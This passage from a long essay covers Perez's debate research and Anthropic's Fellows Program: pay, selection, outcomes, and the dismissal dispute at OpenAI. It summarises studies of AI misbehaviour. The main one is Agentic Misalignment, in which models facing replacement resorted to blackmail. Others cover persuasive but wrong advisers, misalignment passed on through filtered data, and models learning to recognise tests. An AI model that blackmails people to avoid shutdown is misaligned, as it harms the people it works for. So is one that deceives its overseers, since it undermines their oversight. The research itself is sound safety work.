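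With a single adviser, persuasion had the opposite effect. If the adviser has the wrong answer half the time and always persuades the judge, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%, no better than chance. In a debate, an equally persuasive opponent can use the story to expose a false claim. Verified quotations seem to matter here. The stronger debaters used more of them, and when the researchers took quotations away, the model judge became less accurate because a debater with the wrong answer could invent a plausible account. The judge was most accurate when it saw quotations without arguments, which suggests that evidence helped it more than eloquence did.

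That makes the title broader than the result. The debaters knew more than the judge only because they had read a story, and a program checked their quotations for the judge. A future model might instead reason better, in ways the judge can't follow, or know things it can't quote. The debaters had also received training that encourages honesty, and sometimes conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer, which a deceptive model might not do. Longer debates didn't help, and weaker model judges became less accurate after two rounds.

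This is the only one of the three papers with a documented connection to MATS. Akbir Khan, a doctoral student at University College London, led the project. MATS's *Summer 2023* lists John Hughes and Dan Valentine as its scholars on the paper, and both thank the programme for part of their funding. According to MATS's *John Hughes*, Perez had mentored Hughes since that summer. Hughes ran the experiments with language models, and Valentine ran those with people. Perez advised on the research, helped edit the paper and, according to its contributions statement, produced "a tremendous amount of experimental ideas". The paper won a best paper award in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Hughes later led another paper, co-authored by Perez and listed by MATS, which found that the safeguards on leading models were not robust.

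Later work supports the basic result and makes the problem of the single adviser look more serious. In a small course project, *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming found that debate could still help when the debaters were not optimised for persuasion. A 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and others, including Khan and Perez, which MATS also lists, examined what happens when ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards a model for convincing people. On questions from the same reading test, the training made the model better at persuading people under time pressure but no better at answering. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1%. Training a single model on human approval can therefore produce the persuasive but unreliable adviser that Khan and colleagues had created on purpose.

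The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable debaters and judges than GPT-4-Turbo, so the 2024 accuracy figures are out of date. Debate between models that reason better than their judge is a harder test, and the most important one for scalable oversight.

### What they share and where they differ

None of the three main results required training a model with reinforcement learning. The comment and debate papers relied heavily on best-of-N sampling, which Perez recommends trying first, and conditional training is ordinary pretraining with tags. This kept the methods simple, but collecting human judgments was sometimes expensive or slow. Annotation and human evaluation for the comment paper cost $40,000, and human judges spent over a thousand hours on the debate paper. Korbak and colleagues used automatic scores instead, so their paper is the least informative about what people prefer.

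The approaches in the three papers also differ in how capable the supervisor must be. A comment is useful only if its writer can see what is wrong, and a tag only if a program can detect the fault in a sentence or a line of code. A judge in a debate can know less than the models, as long as there is evidence to check. Debate is therefore the most likely of the three to remain useful as models overtake their supervisors. But it also depends most on conditions that Khan and colleagues could arrange in an experiment and that a developer may not be able to reproduce in practice.

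## The Anthropic Fellows Program and where its researchers go

In late 2024, Anthropic announced its own programme for people who wanted to move into safety research. In the planned pilot, Anthropic researchers would mentor 10 to 15 fellows working full-time for six months. Anthropic's researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and the company took this as evidence that newcomers could speed up its work. One of its examples was the debate paper, which Perez had advised on.

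The notice listed Perez first among 14 potential mentors, ahead of Jan Leike and Evan Hubinger, but a later Anthropic list put him last, so the order is poor evidence that he founded or ran the programme. However, the pilot closely resembled the internships he had advertised in 2021, including the goal of a first-author paper. The main difference was that Anthropic funded the pilot, whereas philanthropy had funded his early mentees.

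Fellows weren't Anthropic employees and didn't work from its offices. They used only open-source models and interfaces available to any paying customer. They therefore had no access to Anthropic's unreleased models, but outsiders could repeat their experiments.

### Pay, length and selection

The pilot paid fellows $2,100 a week and gave them a shared research budget of about $10,000 per person per month. Together, these come to roughly $115,000 per fellow over six months. Fifteen fellows would have cost about $1.7 million, before benefits and mentors' time. That is slightly more than Open Philanthropy's three grants for Perez's outside projects combined.

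| Cohort | Weekly stipend | Length | Monthly research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $2,100 | Six months | About $10,000 |
| October 2025 | $2,100 | Two months, with up to four more | About $15,000 |
| May and July 2026 | $3,850 | Four months | About $15,000 |
| January 2027 | $4,615 | Four months | About $15,000 |

The latest stipend figure comes from Anthropic's posting for economics and policy fellows. Safety and security fellows got the same pay as each other in earlier rounds, so they probably get the new rate too. It works out at about $20,000 a month, more than twice what the Astra Fellowship pays. The higher stipend makes it easier for an experienced engineer with a family to join, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it wanted mid-career people like this. It also makes it harder for non-profit programmes to compete for them.

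In 2025, fellows started with two months, and Anthropic extended their time according to how well the collaboration was going. This put them under some pressure and, like MATS scholars, they had a reason to hide problems from the people judging them. A fixed four months removes some of that pressure, though it is less time than Perez allowed for his own MATS projects.

Applicants in 2025 supplied references, took a 90-minute Python test and then had a 55-minute coding interview with no machine learning in it. Those who got through discussed research ideas with a team lead for 15 minutes and did a five-hour take-home project. Anthropic told applicants that most automated coding tests were "pretty bad" but that its Python test was unusually good. MATS had less success with its own programming test. The take-home project is much closer to the actual work, so I expect it to be more informative.

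Fellows don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning, and Anthropic says successful ones have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. But they need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada, because Anthropic doesn't sponsor visas for them, and this excludes a lot of people from a programme meant to widen the field.

### New tracks and the Residency

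By July 2026 Anthropic had expanded the programme beyond safety, adding fellowships in security, economics and societal impacts, reinforcement learning, and machine learning systems and performance (Anthropic, 2026). It had also changed the programme's stated purpose from accelerating "AI safety research" to fostering "AI research and engineering talent".

Some of the new fellows work on capabilities, or what models can do, rather than on safety. Constellation, which handles applications and runs the Berkeley workspace, supports only the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports the capabilities fellows itself. But all applicants used the same portal, and Anthropic considered them for every track by default, though they could state a preference. Anthropic said it was working on separate applications for later rounds.

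In autumn 2026, Anthropic opened two further routes for people with established careers. One, the Residency, is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Placements last six weeks, three months or six months and are preferably in San Francisco. Anthropic pays residents at an annual rate of $350,000 to $500,000 and gives them a mentor and time for self-study.

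Anthropic's *Resident*, an older job notice, offered people from other fields 6 to 12 months of research with a mentor. The 2026 version is shorter and aimed at more senior people. It also extends beyond alignment. Jobmeerkat's *Anthropic Research Resident* (2026), a summary of the British advertisement, includes machine learning systems and reinforcement learning among the teams' areas.

The other route is for philosophers, cognitive scientists, economists, lawyers and policy researchers. Anthropic offers Conceptual Reasoning Fellows $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of testing and improving how Claude reasons about questions that have no checkable answer. Unlike the original fellows, they work with Anthropic's internal evaluation tools.

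### Blackmail in a simulated company

The fellows' best-known safety study is probably *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which Perez co-authored. Fellows put 16 leading models from several companies into simulated businesses, where each model could read sensitive information and send emails without asking anyone. They then gave the model a reason to act against the business: either it was about to be replaced, or its goals conflicted with the company's. Models from different developers responded with harmful behaviour, including blackmail.

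The model organism here is a test setting rather than a specially trained model. The result is uncomfortable because these were ordinary models in an unusual situation, and nobody had trained them to blackmail people.

One objection is that the situation is contrived. Blackmail requires a secret, a way to threaten someone and a motive, and the researchers supplied all three. An AI assistant in a real office will rarely have all three at once, so nobody can use the results to estimate how often deployed models would blackmail their employers. A model might also recognise the set-up as fiction and act as the story seems to require.

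Anthropic generally defends such work as a way to prepare for future risks through controlled demonstrations. That seems right, though incomplete. A company that gives a model access to its email wants to know about a dangerous response before the circumstances that trigger it arise by accident. Testing 16 models also makes it unlikely that the results come from a quirk of one company's training. But it doesn't address the worry about fiction, because all the models learned from much the same stories.

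Later training gives some reason for optimism. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the dilemmas in the training were other people's. Training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

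They also tried the more obvious approach of training on cases like those in the test. The model's test scores improved, but its results in separate audits of its behaviour did not. So a low blackmail rate after training can mean that a model has learned to recognise blackmail tests, and researchers need different tests to find out whether anything else has changed.

### Results under other mentors

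Much of the programme's best work did not involve Perez. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and others, with mentors including Samuel Marks and Owain Evans, discovered what they call subliminal learning. They had a "teacher" model with a preference for owls generate sequences of numbers. When they trained a second model on those numbers, it developed the same preference, though owls never appeared in the data.

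Misalignment spread in the same way, even after strict filtering of the data. This matters because developers often train new models on the output of older ones and rely on filters to remove anything bad. The effect occurred only when both models had started from the same base model, which suggests that the trait depends on something the two models share internally, and not on a hidden message that any reader could decode from the numbers.

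Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski worked on interpretability under Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey. They released tools for drawing attribution graphs, which partly trace the internal steps that lead a model to an answer. The tools also let other researchers change one of those steps and see whether the answer changes.

Winnie Xiao and Cole Killian, mentored by Nicholas Carlini and Alwin Peng, built agents that attack smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. The agents found weaknesses worth $4.6 million, and two of the flaws they found were previously unknown. The paper's finding that such attacks can now pay for themselves is useful to defenders, but also to thieves.

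Anthropic has also put at least one fellow's project to use. The fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks using only a handful of examples, and Anthropic says the method became a key part of the safeguards on its more capable models.

### What the outcome figures can show

Anthropic has published several sets of figures on what fellows achieve. They aren't quite comparable.

| Fellows covered | Papers | Jobs at Anthropic |
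|---|---|---|
| First cohort | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% joined |
| "Previous cohorts", in the posting for May and July 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received an offer |
| Earlier cohorts, as of July 2026 | Over 80% in one cohort | 25–50% received an offer |
| More than 200 participants, as of autumn 2026 | Over 65% published | Over 35% joined |

Anthropic first reported that over 40% of the first cohort had joined the company. It later wrote that over 40% of fellows in previous cohorts had received an offer, which some may have turned down. By July 2026, it attributed the 80% figure for papers to only one of its earlier cohorts.

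Both shares are lower in the latest figures, but this needn't mean the programme got worse. Recent fellows have had less time to finish a paper, and a programme that grows from about a dozen people to more than 200 will probably accept a wider range of applicants. The number hired has also risen sharply, from about five (40% of the pilot, if it was as small as planned) to about 70 (35% of 200). The true number may differ a bit from 70, since the latest hiring figure covers only finished cohorts.

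We can't tell from this how much the fellowship itself contributed. Anthropic picks people who do well on coding tests and research tasks, and some of them would have found safety jobs anyway. A fairer test would be to follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place and count how many were publishing safety research a year later. If most were, the programme would mainly be a good way of spotting talent.

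If 35% of fellows joined Anthropic, up to 65% did something else, and Anthropic says only that it has supported "many more" to work on safety at other organisations. It also doesn't break the figures down by mentor, so they don't show how well Perez's own fellows did.

MATS is older and larger, but its figures have similar gaps. In August 2026, MATS counted over 630 researchers who had co-written more than 215 papers and founded organisations such as Apollo Research. Dividing one number by the other would be misleading, since several scholars often share a paper. MATS says that people from its Anthropic stream often end up at Redwood Research or at Anthropic and OpenAI, two companies building the most advanced models.

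### Two former mentees

Akbir Khan, who led the debate paper, quickly went from mentee to mentor. Within a year of the paper's publication, he was on Anthropic's first list of potential mentors for the Fellows Program, alongside Perez, and he was still listed in summer 2025. The 2026 lists don't include him, but they name only some of the mentors. If the programme works as intended, it grows partly because people who have recently learned to run a project can help the next group.

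Tomek Korbak, who led the paper on pretraining with human preferences, became a safety researcher at OpenAI. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had dismissed Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". Balesni had been one of Perez's interviewers in 2024. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

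All three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. The two accounts could both be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing legitimate safety work. Whether dismissal was fair would then depend on what was shared and what the rule was for.

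### Whether the field needs this pipeline

Anthropic argues that the programme widens the field, which it thinks needs more people and more varied perspectives. The stipends, the lack of formal requirements and the public papers fit that aim.

Anthropic also recruits through the programme. In a 2025 advertisement for someone to run it, Anthropic described building "one of the premier pipelines for AI safety research and talent development". It said that in recent months the Fellows Program and similar collaborations had produced most of the Alignment Science team's papers and new hires. Perez now leads that team. The person hired would help place fellows at Anthropic and other safety organisations, but fellows spend four months working with Anthropic researchers on Anthropic's priorities, so many may want to stay.

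Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks safety-minded people shouldn't work at these companies. On October 8, 2026, the day before OpenAI announced the dismissals, he published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Someone who agrees with him could still value the fellowship as training, since fellows publish their work and are free to go elsewhere, but would object to the job offer at the end.

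One reason to accept an offer is that people inside a company can change its products. The method from the jailbreak work, for example, might have remained a paper but became part of Anthropic's safeguards. Staff can also study models that the public can't use. Korbak's dismissal is a reason to decline. Whichever account of it is right, a company can remove the people who look for problems in its models, and its remaining researchers know this. Fellows who hope for an offer have a milder version of the same problem, since they may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses their likely employer.

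I find Anthropic's case fairly convincing for the original programme, which paid newcomers to do public safety research that few others would have funded. The case is weaker for the 2026 programme. A fellowship in reinforcement learning or systems performance may make Anthropic's models more capable without making anyone safer, and an engineer who came for the safety work could end up in one through the shared application. It would help to separate the applications and to count how many fellows still work on safety a few years later, including those who never joined Anthropic.
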